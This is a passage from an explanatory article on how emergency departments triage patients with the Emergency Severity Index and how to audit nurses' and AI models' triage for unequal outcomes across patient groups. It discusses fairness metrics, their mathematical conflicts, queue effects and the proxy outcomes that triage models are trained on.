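# Auditing emergency triage for unequal outcomes across patient groups, from the Emergency Severity Index to AI models

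## How emergency departments decide who is seen first

Emergency departments sort arriving patients by how soon each needs care, a process called triage. In the United States, a nurse usually does the sorting, and most departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). Large studies have found that ESI scores differ in level or accuracy by patients' race, sex, age and language. Some hospitals now also give triage nurses software that predicts how sick a patient is. An audit of triage tests whether the process treats or serves patient groups differently, and it can examine scores from either a nurse or a program. In both cases, the auditor needs to know how patients are scored and how the score affects their wait.

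### What a triage level changes

When more patients arrive than an emergency department's beds, nurses and physicians can handle, some of them have to wait. US departments took in more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for the current version of the scale. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) reviews research that links long waits to higher mortality, more hospital admissions and higher costs. While a physician treats one patient, others wait, and in practice their triage scores determine their place in the queue.

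Triage also determines where in the department patients are seen. In a joint policy statement, ACEP and ENA (2025), the US professional bodies for emergency physicians and emergency nurses, define triage as a rapid evaluation of acuity that establishes the order "and/or location" in which staff see the patient. Acuity is how urgently a patient needs care, judged by the risk of harm from waiting. The triage category also affects which type of clinician the patient sees, such as a physician or a nurse practitioner, according to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

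*Chapter 3. Introduction to the Emergency Severity Index*, from AHRQ's handbook for version 4 of the scale (the previous version), describes how emergency departments handle patients at each level. A team sees a level-1 patient immediately, with the physician at the bedside. For a level-2 patient, the nurse can start care without a physician by placing an intravenous line, giving oxygen or taking an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and the patient should ideally be in a treatment bed within ten minutes. Level-3 patients are stable in the short term but often need a fuller work-up. Patients at levels 4 and 5 can safely wait several hours, and a department can send them to a "fast track" area for simple cases.

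The ten-minute figure is a recommendation. Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales, the ESI does not tie each category to a time within which a physician should see the patient. The wait implied by level 3 therefore varies between hospitals and from one evening to the next.

| Level | How the nurse reaches it | What usually follows | Adult visits at 21 hospitals, 2016–2020 (Sax and colleagues) |
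|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention | Physician and team at the bedside at once | 33,491 |
| 2 | High-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Treatment bed, ideally within 10 minutes | 929,555 |
| 3 | Nurse expects two or more types of resource | A wait, then a fuller work-up | 3,262,047 |
| 4 | Nurse expects one type of resource | Possibly several hours' wait, or fast track | 1,046,806 |
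| 5 | Nurse expects no resources | Possibly several hours' wait, or fast track | 43,277 |

In these data, from Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California, more than 60 percent of visits were rated level 3, compared with 30 to 40 percent in the earlier studies AHRQ cited. The crowding matters because the nurse must decide the order among patients who share a level. AHRQ gives the example of an older person with a probable hip fracture, who belongs at level 3 but whom the nurse would probably put in a bed before the other level-3 patients. The recorded score doesn't show that choice, so an audit of scores alone would miss it.

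### The four questions

The nurse works through four questions, labeled A to D, and stops as soon as A or B gets a yes.

Question A is whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention. Such interventions include help with breathing, an electric shock to the heart, blood or large volumes of fluid, and emergency drugs such as epinephrine. Patients who are unresponsive, have no pulse or are in severe respiratory distress are assigned level 1. Diagnostic tests do not count, however urgent, so needing a brain scan for a suspected stroke does not make a stable patient level 1. The level also does not depend on whether the patient is likely to go home afterwards. Someone with dangerously low blood sugar is level 1 even though they may recover and leave the same day.

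Question B identifies patients who can survive a short delay but should not have one. The nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, whether the patient is newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, and whether the patient is in severe pain or distress. One yes is enough for level 2. High-risk situations include signs of a stroke, a fever in someone on chemotherapy, and chest pain that might come from the heart. A pain rating of 7 out of 10 or more requires the nurse to consider level 2 but not to assign it, since a patient with a sprained ankle may rate the pain 8 out of 10 and still be able to wait. The Emergency Nurses Association wants the patient's own report "corroborated with clinical observation," so the nurse must decide how well the patient's appearance and behavior support the rating.

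For everyone else, the nurse goes on to question C and predicts how many types of resource the patient will use before a clinician can decide where the patient goes next. A prediction of two or more types puts the patient at level 3, one at level 4, and none at level 5. A blood count and an electrolyte panel count as one resource because both are laboratory tests, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Intravenous fluids and specialist consultations also count, but tablets, crutches, splints and the physical examination do not.

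Question D is a check on the answer to C, using vital signs. For adults the limits are:

- heart rate above 100 beats per minute
- breathing rate above 20 breaths per minute
- oxygen saturation below 92 percent

Readings beyond these limits are called "danger zone" vital signs in version 4 and "high-risk" vital signs in version 5. Children have separate limits that depend on age. If even one reading is past its limit, the nurse considers moving the patient up to level 2 but does not have to. In one of the handbook's worked cases, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3 because her other vital signs are normal. In another, a 72-year-old with chronic lung disease has an infected cat bite. Her oxygen saturation of 91 percent is usual for her, and a nurse could easily attribute her fast heart rate and breathing to her lung disease too. The Emergency Nurses Association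 assigns her to level 2 because her steroid medication may be masking her body's response to a serious infection.

Levels 1 and 2 are based on urgency, while levels 3 to 5 are based largely on how much work the nurse expects the patient to need, with urgency considered again only through the vital signs. In the handbook's example, a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 in a department that routinely takes throat cultures and level 5 in one that doesn't, despite being equally sick in both. The handbook also says that a patient should need the same general resources in any emergency department, which is hard to reconcile with this example. The association defends the resource count as a way of getting patients to the right area, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But it is a weaker guide to who would be harmed by waiting, which becomes a real problem once software learns from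 resource use.

### One patient, two possible scores

Ruth, an invented patient aged 56, walks into the emergency department on a busy evening. Since lunch she has felt pressure low in her chest, along with nausea and tiredness. She is alert, her color is normal and her blood pressure is 138 over 84.

The answer to question A is no. If Ruth had been sweating heavily with a systolic pressure of 80, she would have been level 1. For question B, the nurse decides whether Ruth could have an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle. If the nurse thinks she could, Ruth is level 2, and staff should find her a bed and take an ECG within ten minutes of her arrival.

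Now suppose a different nurse hears "since lunch" and "nausea" and thinks of indigestion. No measurement has ruled that out, so the nurse goes on to question C. Ruth will need blood tests and an ECG, which count as two types of resource and put her at level 3. At question D, her breathing rate is 18 and her oxygen saturation is 97 percent, but her heart rate is 104. AHRQ used the same heart rate in the version 4 handbook to show that the nurse decides whether to raise such an adult to level 2 or keep the patient at level 3. The second nurse attributes Ruth's heart rate to worry and keeps her at level 3.

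The first nurse is right under the current handbook. The Emergency Nurses Association lists active chest pain suspicious for a coronary syndrome as a level-2 situation, warns that heart attacks can present as fatigue and nausea, and asks nurses to pay close attention to female patients. But the second nurse reached level 3 without crossing any numerical threshold. If that nurse made an error, it was in interpreting the patient's story at question B, and the only numerical step left room to confirm that interpretation. If a patient's sex, race or accent affects how a nurse hears a complaint, that effect is most likely to change the score at question B.

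The score usually stays the same after that. Under the association's rule, a nurse may change it only to a more urgent level, and only if the patient gets worse in the waiting area. Nobody should revise it after a physician has seen the patient. This helps auditors because the record holds a judgment made at arrival, before anyone knew the diagnosis. But the levels are ranks, and the association warns that they "cannot be meaningfully averaged." A difference of 0.1 between two groups' mean scores could come from a few patients moving between levels 2 and 3, where the stakes are high, or from the same number moving between levels 4 and 5.

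### Where the scale came from

Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised the ESI in 1998. Two university hospitals began using it in 1999, and five more hospitals followed in 2000. Version 4 moved patients who were still breathing but needed a breathing tube up from level 2 to level 1, so level 1 has a slightly narrower meaning in records from before that change.

The Emergency Nurses Association took over the scale in 2019 and released the version 5 handbook in March 2023, announcing it in *ENA Updates Emergency Severity Index Resources to Improve Patient Triage* (2023). The four steps are essentially unchanged, but the association dropped two questions from step B because nurses in crowded departments had been scoring patients by the number of free beds. It also describes colleagues pressing triage nurses to downgrade patients for the same reason, and calls the practice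 dangerous.

Version 5 also has a section on bias, in which the association warns that racial, age and gender bias can lead nurses to ignore critical cues. It cites studies that reported undertriage of minority and older patients, and concedes that some practice cases in its previous edition had reinforced bias. It recommends training and self-reflection for nurses but adds no new safeguard to the algorithm itself. Sax and colleagues leave open whether this guidance has changed triage scores, since all their data come from version 4, and they call for follow-up studies.

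The association reports that 94 percent of US emergency departments use the ESI. That figure comes from *Are Emergency Departments in the United States Following Recommendations* (Worth and colleagues, 2019), a survey of nurses recruited from all regions of the country. Sax and colleagues say only "over 70%," citing a 2012 article. The older figure is probably out of date, and the newer one depends on which nurses chose to answer, but both make the ESI by far the most widely used triage scale in the country.

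### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the case warrants, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one. Sax and colleagues estimate that one or the other happened in about a third of the visits they studied.

Undertriage harms the patient who gets the wrong score by delaying their care, while overtriage mostly harms other people. The overtriaged patient is seen early, perhaps with some unnecessary tests, and takes a bed someone else would have had. *ESI Triage Distribution in U.S. Emergency Departments* (Chmielewski and Moretz, 2022) describes overtriage as a misallocation of scarce resources at a time of overcrowding. Suppose one bed comes free while Ruth, who was undertriaged, waits at level 3 and a man with a minor complaint, who was overtriaged, waits at level 2. He goes in first, and only her chart will show a problem, the long wait.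 If three beds had been free, neither error would have done much harm, so the same rate of mistakes does more damage on a crowded night.

The delay caused by a wrong score can be measured for at least some conditions. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses. They compared patients whom nurses had undertriaged with those scored correctly, adjusting for age, vital signs, other illnesses and many other factors. Among patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, those who were undertriaged waited about 46 minutes for a physician to order a chest scan, compared with 37 for those scored correctly, and about 48 minutes for an order for a drug that slows the heart, compared with 31. Among patients with bleeding around the brain, physicians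 ordered the head scan only 2.4 minutes later for those who were undertriaged, a gap that the researchers doubt is clinically meaningful. They ordered blood-pressure medication 33 minutes later, though the evidence that it helps these patients is limited.

With the third diagnosis, a major type of heart attack, the difference in time to an ECG was less than a minute. Nurses had given a middling score to 16 percent of these patients. But every hospital in the study had a standing rule that the triage nurse should get an ECG done quickly, and the median time to an ECG order was under five minutes whatever the score. A fixed rule used alongside the score can evidently protect a patient from a bad score. It would probably protect Ruth, provided the second nurse wrote down "chest pain" and not "indigestion." About a fifth of the heart-attack patients did not have chest pain as a leading complaint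 when they arrived.

### Two families of software

A triage model is software that uses patterns learned from data to recommend a triage level or rank patients. The two main families of these models work quite differently.

The first consists of models trained on hospital records. For many past visits, developers pair what staff knew at arrival, such as age, complaint, vital signs and earlier illnesses, with a target, an outcome the hospital recorded later, such as whether the patient was admitted. Training adjusts the model until its estimates fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The model can then estimate the outcome for a new patient. Sax's team at Kaiser Permanente set out to use more than six million visits to build a tool that would predict critical illness, hospital admission and suitability for fast track. Under the plan AHRQ describes, the nurse would see the risk estimates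 in the electronic record and still do the sorting.

Several Johns Hopkins hospitals have gone further and replaced the ESI with a nurse's assessment combined with a tool of this kind, according to the trade-press article *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*. The tool's developers analyze each hospital's past visits for three outcomes: admission; intensive care or death; and surgery or another procedure. All three occur after triage and are imperfect proxies for urgency.

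The second family consists of general language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text. They can be used for triage without being trained on a hospital's outcomes. The user describes a case and asks for an ESI level, or describes two patients and asks which should go first. For Ruth, a records-based model would take her age, her heart rate and a code for her complaint and return a number, such as a 20 percent chance of admission. A language model would take a paragraph about her and return a sentence containing an ESI level, which might change depending on whether the paragraph mentioned her lunch or her chest symptoms first.

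## Measures of unequal triage and why they conflict

An auditor who compares two groups of patients has to decide what should be equal between them, whether a nurse or a program assigns the triage level. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 fairness measures in 42 studies, only 19 of them explicitly meant for health care. Six are enough to understand the argument about triage. If one group contains a larger share of urgent patients than the other, and triage is imperfect, no scoring method can satisfy all six.

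### Six measures

If we treat ESI levels 1 and 2 as an urgent flag, and assume for now that the auditor knows which patients needed prompt care, each visit is counted in one of four groups. True positives (TP) are urgent patients who were flagged, and false negatives (FN) are urgent patients who were not (undertriage). False positives (FP) are patients who could have waited but were flagged (overtriage), and true negatives (TN) are patients who could have waited and were not flagged.

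| What is equal | Calculation within each group | What equality means to a patient in the waiting room |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of urgent assignment | (TP + FP) / all visits | Members of both groups are equally likely to get an urgent level, whatever brought them in |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | A patient in danger has the same chance of an urgent level in either group |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | A patient who could wait has the same chance of going ahead of others in either group |
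| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Among patients with an urgent level, the same share of each group truly needed it |
| Calibration | Urgent patients at a given level or score / all patients at that level or score | A given level stands for the same danger in either group |
| Result of an identity swap | Level for the patient, compared with the level for the same patient with another identity | The patient would have received the same level as a member of the other group |

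Computer scientists call equal rates of urgent assignment "statistical parity" or "demographic parity," equal precision "predictive parity," and equal sensitivity "equal opportunity," a term from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

In symbols, let Y = 1 mark a truly urgent patient, F = 1 a patient with the flag, and G the group. Equal sensitivity requires

P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

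and equal precision requires

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = b).

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients who are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged patients who are truly urgent. Everyone at the triage desk can see who has been flagged, but nobody knows yet who is truly urgent. Sensitivity matters most to Ruth, the patient with chest pressure whom one nurse put at level 2 and another at level 3. Precision is more useful to a physician deciding how much to trust a level 2 rating.

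Calibration resembles precision but applies at each level separately. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a well-calibrated score can have unequal precision across groups at a given cutoff. Suppose that in both groups 90 percent of level-1 patients and 40 percent of level-2 patients are truly urgent. If a quarter of group A's flagged patients are at level 1, but only a tenth of group B's, precision is 52.5 percent in group A and 45 percent in group B. For software that produces a percentage, auditors can apply a stricter version of calibration. For example, of the patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent, about 20 percent in each group should turn out to be urgent.

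The identity swap concerns one patient at a time. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. For a patient with record X = x in group a, the condition is

P(F[G←a] = y | X = x, G = a) = P(F[G←b] = y | X = x, G = a)

for every possible decision y, where F[G←b] is the decision the patient would have received as a member of group b. Calculating it requires a causal model, a set of equations for how group membership affects everything else in the record. The analyst infers the patient's background characteristics from the record, changes the group, recalculates whatever depends on the group, and only then looks at the new decision.

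That is a much bigger change than editing one word. Replacing "woman" with "man" in Ruth's notes leaves her nausea and tiredness in place, but if Ruth had been male all along, the symptoms and medical history might have been different. Leaving group membership out of the record doesn't guarantee fairness either. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that sees only the color of a car. If people of one race more often prefer red cars, and aggressive drivers of every race prefer them too, the insurer will overcharge people of that race even though they have no more accidents than anyone else.

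A simple swap is still useful because it can reveal problems that group statistics do not show. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) describes a language model that is well calibrated by sex yet fails swap tests. But full counterfactual fairness is an awkward goal for triage. Kusner and colleagues would base decisions on factors that group membership does not cause. If discrimination has left some patients with worse heart disease, a triage system that discounted their danger because of its cause would harm them again.

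### Why the measures cannot all hold

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 visits, with 200 urgent patients in group A and 100 in group B, and triage has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a precision of 50 percent in both. In group A, nurses flag 160 of the 200 urgent patients, and because half of all flags are wrong, they also flag 160 patients who could have waited. In group B, they flag 80 urgent patients and 80 who could have waited. Group A's 160 false alarms come from 800 non-urgent patients, a rate of 20 percent, while group B's 80 come from 900, a rate of 8.9 percent. Because the groups have different shares of urgent patients, equal sensitivity and precision make this gap unavoidable, even if nurses treat everyone the same way.

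Chouldechova gives the general rule:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here FPR is the false-alarm rate, p the share of the group that is urgent (the base rate), PPV the precision and TPR the sensitivity. A group of N patients contains pN urgent ones, and triage correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or one when precision is 50 percent. Dividing the total number of wrong flags by the (1−p)N patients who could have waited gives the formula. If precision and sensitivity are equal across groups but p differs, the false-alarm rates must differ.

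A hospital could try to close the gap by flagging 100 more non-urgent patients in group B. That would raise the group's false-alarm rate to 20 percent, but only 31 percent of its flags would then be correct, against 50 percent of group A's. Alternatively, the hospital could keep precision at 50 percent and lower group A's false-alarm rate to 8.9 percent. Nurses would then find only about 71 of group A's 200 urgent patients, down from 160, which would be hard to defend as fairer.

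This result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova showed that, because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the data reoffended, equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

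In triage, though, a false alarm usually benefits the patient by moving them up the queue, whereas it harms a defendant, who may go to jail because of it. In the worked example, group A's non-urgent patients are more than twice as likely as group B's to get an early bed they don't need.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores that take many values. They require calibration within each group, the same average score for urgent patients in both groups, and the same average score for non-urgent patients in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group must add up to the number of urgent patients in it. Let x be the average score of a non-urgent patient and y the average score of an urgent one. For the two groups above,

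800x + 200y = 200 and 900x + 100y = 100.

The first equation gives x = (1−y)/4 and the second gives x = (1−y)/9. Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every urgent patient scores 100 percent and every other patient scores zero. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to nurses as much as to software.

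Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The size of the difference in base rates therefore matters when an auditor interprets a gap. If the urgent shares had been 11 and 10 percent, equal precision and sensitivity would have made the false-alarm rates differ by only one percentage point. A hospital with nearly equal base rates could not attribute an 11-point gap to the formula.

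Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that reads ambulance records from a German emergency department and assigns categories on the Manchester scale. For the most urgent category, its sensitivity was almost the same for men (87 percent) and women (85 percent), but its precision was 27 percent for men and 16 percent for women. By Chouldechova's formula, either a smaller share of women truly belonged in that category, or a larger share of the other women were wrongly placed in it, or both. If the false-alarm rates were equal, the odds of belonging in the category would have to be nearly twice as high for men as for women. The precision gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and a manual check found that about 30 percent of the triage labels in the data were wrong.

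### What scarcity adds

An emergency department can't see every patient first, whereas a court could in principle rate every defendant low-risk. Suppose six patients are waiting for one physician, who spends 15 minutes with each. Moving the sixth patient to second place saves that patient an hour and delays four others by 15 minutes each, so the total waiting time stays the same. The change is well worth making if the sixth patient has bleeding around the brain and the other four have sprains, but it is a mistake if the sixth patient was wrongly judged urgent and Ruth was in third place.

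Errors in one group's scores can therefore harm another group whose scores are correct. Suppose nurses become more cautious with group A, and its false-alarm rate rises from 20 to 30 percent. For every 1,000 group A visits, 80 more non-urgent patients then move ahead of others. Group B's patients wait longer, even though their triage levels and the group's 80 percent sensitivity haven't changed. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* notes that overtriage keeps sicker patients in the waiting area, so group A's urgent patients may wait longer too.

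In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025) estimated how long software that reorders brain scans delays the patients it does not prioritize. In their model, one moderately busy radiologist reads the scans, and the software moves patients with a suspected blocked brain artery to the front. It does not move up patients with a subdural hemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull. The researchers then made the software flag scans more readily. The time saved for patients with a blocked artery peaked at a false-alarm rate of about 20 percent, when the delay for patients with a bleed averaged less than about 15 minutes. Beyond that rate, the savings shrank because false alarms took more of the places at the front, and the delay for patients with a bleed grew to about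 50 minutes. The queues were simulated, and the groups were defined by diagnosis rather than race or sex, but the same mechanism would operate in a waiting room.

Nurses also choose the order among patients who share a level. If a nurse always called group A's level-2 patients before group B's, every measure based on levels could be equal while group B waited longer, so an audit needs to look at times as well. *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling, 2026) treats time as an outcome, comparing how long 413,893 cases at a Boston emergency department took, separately at each ESI level. It also discusses a lottery among patients with similar conditions, which would remove the nurse's discretion over ties.

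### Why averages can hide the worst gap

Critically ill patients are a small share of emergency visits. In the Kaiser Permanente data, nurses assigned level 1 to only 0.6 percent of visits, so an error rate calculated over all visits mostly reflects patients who were never in immediate danger.

Suppose two groups each make 1,000 emergency visits, 20 of them by critically ill patients. Nurses undertriage 2 of the 20 (10 percent) in one group and 8 of the 20 (40 percent) in the other. They also make 294 errors in the remaining 980 visits in each group. The overall error rates are 29.6 and 30.2 percent, and most readers would probably find a gap of 0.6 percentage points reassuring. If nurses made six fewer errors among the second group's milder cases, the overall rates would be equal, but 8 of that group's 20 critically ill patients would still be undertriaged.

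Larger categories can hide differences between smaller groups in the same way. Roller and colleagues report that their model correctly identified 86 percent of the patients in the most urgent category overall, but 78 percent of those under 18 and 67 percent of those whose age was missing from the record. Audits also need to check combinations of characteristics. Matos and colleagues give the example of an 80-year-old Black woman, whose disadvantages might not appear in separate analyses by age, race and sex. Each further division leaves fewer critically ill patients in each group, so the estimates become less certain.

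### Should sensitivity come first?

The argument for putting sensitivity first is that missing an urgent patient may do much more harm than making another patient wait needlessly. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) argues that extra false alarms are more acceptable than extra misses when a model detects a serious condition needing immediate treatment. It also recommends equal sensitivity across groups when a condition is more common in one of them, because differences in prevalence don't affect sensitivity.

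The alternatives look weak by comparison. Even perfect triage would fail a test of equal urgent-assignment rates, because in the worked example it would flag 20 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B. Triage with equal precision across groups can still miss most of one group's urgent patients, as long as the few flags that group gets are as reliable as the other group's. A nurse could pass every swap test by assigning all patients to level 3, however urgent their condition.

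But that nurse would also have equal sensitivity across groups, because it would be zero in each. A hospital could also equalize sensitivity by getting worse at recognizing danger in the group it serves better. Hoche and colleagues distinguish an egalitarian goal, which is to minimize the gap between groups, from a "maximin" goal, which is to do the most for the worst-off group. If one policy finds 80 percent of urgent patients in both groups, and another finds 90 percent in one and 84 percent in the other, the second is better under the maximin goal. Because it finds more urgent patients in both groups, patients in either would seem to have little reason to prefer the first. Matos and colleagues similarly recommend a minimum acceptable performance for every group rather than parity above all else.

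Another objection is that sensitivity depends on how recognizable the urgent patients are, though not directly on how many there are. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal sensitivity when the populations differ.

For example, suppose 80 percent of patients with clear warning signs are urgent, 20 percent of those with ambiguous signs are urgent, and no other patients are. Group A has 200 clear and 200 ambiguous patients, and group B has 75 clear and 200 ambiguous, so the groups again contain 200 and 100 urgent patients. A nurse who flags every clear case and no ambiguous ones in both groups will find 160 of the 200 urgent patients in group A but only 60 of the 100 in group B. To raise group B's sensitivity from 60 to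 80 percent, the nurse would have to flag 100 of its ambiguous patients while leaving group A's ambiguous patients at level 3. Equal sensitivity would then require the nurse to treat patients who look the same differently depending on their group.

The 40 urgent patients missed in group B are still in danger, so a sensitivity gap always deserves investigation, but it doesn't establish that the nurse was biased. Pfohl and colleagues add that if the way patients come to be included in the data differs by group, the comparison may be invalid unless the auditor can specify the difference.

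When capacity is limited, equalizing sensitivity across groups can mean reaching fewer urgent patients. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that equal sensitivity can send most of a scarce resource to the group about which a model knows least. Suppose there are 100 early places and two groups of 1,000 patients, each with 100 urgent cases. In the first group, the model can pick out 100 patients of whom 80 are urgent. In the second, it can't distinguish urgent patients from the others, so any 100 it picks include about 10 urgent ones. Giving every place to the first group reaches 80 urgent patients there and none in the second. Equal sensitivity gives about 89 places to the second group and reaches only about 18 urgent patients in total.

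Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a compromise they call achievable equal opportunity. It compares the number of urgent patients found in each group with the number the model could have found if that group had received every place. In this example, the method splits the places evenly and finds 45 urgent patients. With two groups, it always finds at least half the possible maximum.

The example is deliberately extreme, and it assumes the information available to the model is fixed. A triage nurse can ask another question, recheck a vital sign or order a quick ECG. When sensitivity is low because a group's symptoms are harder to interpret, gathering more information is usually better than moving the cutoff.

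On balance, sensitivity among urgent patients should come first in a triage audit, with a minimum standard for every group and the false-alarm rate reported beside it. Matos and colleagues also advise against relying on sensitivity alone, since it depends on a cutoff that may be arbitrary. They see promise in net benefit, which combines both kinds of error:

net benefit = sensitivity × p − false-alarm rate × (1−p) × w

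The weight w is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of finding one urgent patient. Suppose a new policy would raise group B's sensitivity from 80 to 90 percent and its false-alarm rate from 8.9 to 20 percent. It would find 10 more urgent patients but cause 100 more false alarms, or 10 for each additional urgent patient. A department willing to accept 20 false alarms for each urgent patient found (w = 0.05) should adopt the policy, but one willing to accept only four (w = 0.25) should not. The value of w can't be determined from triage records, and it changes with the length of the queue.

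## When a triage model predicts something other than urgency

The worked examples so far assumed that the auditor knows which patients needed prompt care, but hospital records don't contain this information. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* that triage has no gold standard for judging whether a nurse scored a given patient too high or too low. Developers therefore have to train a model to predict something the hospital did record, which may or may not match urgency well.

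Ideally they would train the model on the harm of waiting. For a patient with arrival information x, that is

P(bad outcome | x, seen in two hours) − P(bad outcome | x, seen now).

Staff see each patient either now or later, so no record shows both outcomes. If a patient arrives struggling to breathe and recovers because a team treated her at once, her record may end like that of someone who was never in danger. A patient dying of advanced cancer may have nearly the same high risk of death whether staff see him now or later.

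Any recorded outcome is therefore a stand-in for urgency. Part of the mismatch is medical, since being very ill is not the same as being harmed by a delay. The rest comes from the people and institutions that shape the outcome, such as the physician who decides whether to admit a patient or the ward that has a free bed. If they treat two groups differently, a model can learn that difference as if it reflected how ill the patients were.

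### The usual targets

Hospital admission is a convenient target because it is common and every hospital records it. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained a model on more than a million past visits, and it identified likely admissions hours earlier than current methods, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. Earlier predictions help staff find beds, but admission can understate or overstate a patient's urgency. A level-1 patient with dangerously low blood sugar who goes home the same day counts as a "no," while a level-3 patient with a hip fracture will almost certainly count as a "yes."

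*Initial Emergency Department Triage Narratives for Predicting Hospital Admission* (Konieczka, Żukowska-Karolak and Kłosiewicz, 2026) describes a Polish model trained on 51,735 visits by adults at levels 3 to 5, using triage notes, age, vital signs and other data. The Polish words for "ophthalmology" and "ophthalmic" were among those that raised the predicted chance of admission most, while "pain" and "injury" lowered it. Eye patients probably arrived with a referral and a bed already arranged. The researchers describe admission as a local decision that depends on free beds, referral arrangements and physicians' habits as well as on the patient's need.

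Those habits vary a lot. *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* cites earlier research showing that admission rates differ between regions, between hospitals and between emergency physicians at the same hospital. Khidir, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Consistency in Emergency Department Physician Variation in Propensity for Admission*, found that adjusted admission rates among Medicare patients differed by sex, race and ethnicity, and by whether the patient also had Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Differences like these could make predictions favor some groups, whereas variation unrelated to who the patient was would only make them noisier.

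Admission also differs by race in national data. *Trends of Racial/Ethnic Differences in Emergency Department Care Outcomes Among Adults*, which covers 2005 to 2016, reports that Black adults had 10 percent lower odds of admission than white adults after adjustment for demographic, socioeconomic and clinical factors and for the triage score. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Department Care and Health Outcomes* reports 28 percent lower odds for Black children. Some of this could reflect differences in illness that the data do not capture, and a model trained on the same records cannot separate those differences from unequal treatment.

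Intensive care and death are closer measures of danger, but they are rare and often come long after arrival. Konieczka's team built a second model to predict transfer to intensive care or death in the hospital within seven days, which happened in 123 of 40,190 visits. At a cut-off meant to catch 90 percent of these events, the model flagged a fifth of all visits, with 74 false alarms for every event it caught. Half of the deaths came more than 71 hours after arrival, so it seems unlikely that many of them depended on whether the patient waited twenty minutes or two hours.

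An intensive-care target also ranks patients too low when one quick treatment keeps them out of the unit, as an injection can in a severe allergic reaction. It does the same to patients who decline intensive care, or for whom the unit had no room. Adding deaths to the target moves some of these patients up, including some whom faster care could not help. (Survival has a different role in plans for rationing ventilators.)

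A third option is the amount of care a patient used. The ESI already relies on it at question C, and Sax's team at Kaiser Permanente is building a model of fast-track eligibility, which depends partly on how few types of test and treatment a patient used. This target ranks stable patients with complicated histories too high, because they get many tests, and ranks patients too low if physicians did not take their complaints seriously and ordered little. Beckman Coulter's *The Future of Triage is Here*, a sales page for a competing approach, correctly argues that resource use is "not a sufficient proxy" for severity of illness.

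Finally, developers can train a model on nurses' past scores, but the model then learns to reproduce those scores, including the wrong ones. Guerra-Adames and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to copy triage scores from Bordeaux University Hospital, then gave it male and female versions of the same records. Its agreement with the recorded scores was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, within the range of 0.61 to 0.81 that published studies report for human experts. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level, and 2.2 points more likely when the team repeated the test on a US dataset.

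These effects are small. In Bordeaux, the average difference was about a hundredth of a triage level, and the researchers present it as a pattern in documentation that would need clinical follow-up. But a model that faithfully copied the nurses' scoring would copy that pattern too. If nurses had tended to put women with symptoms like Ruth's at level 3, the model would also put Ruth there, and this would raise its measured accuracy.

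### Cost as a stand-in for illness

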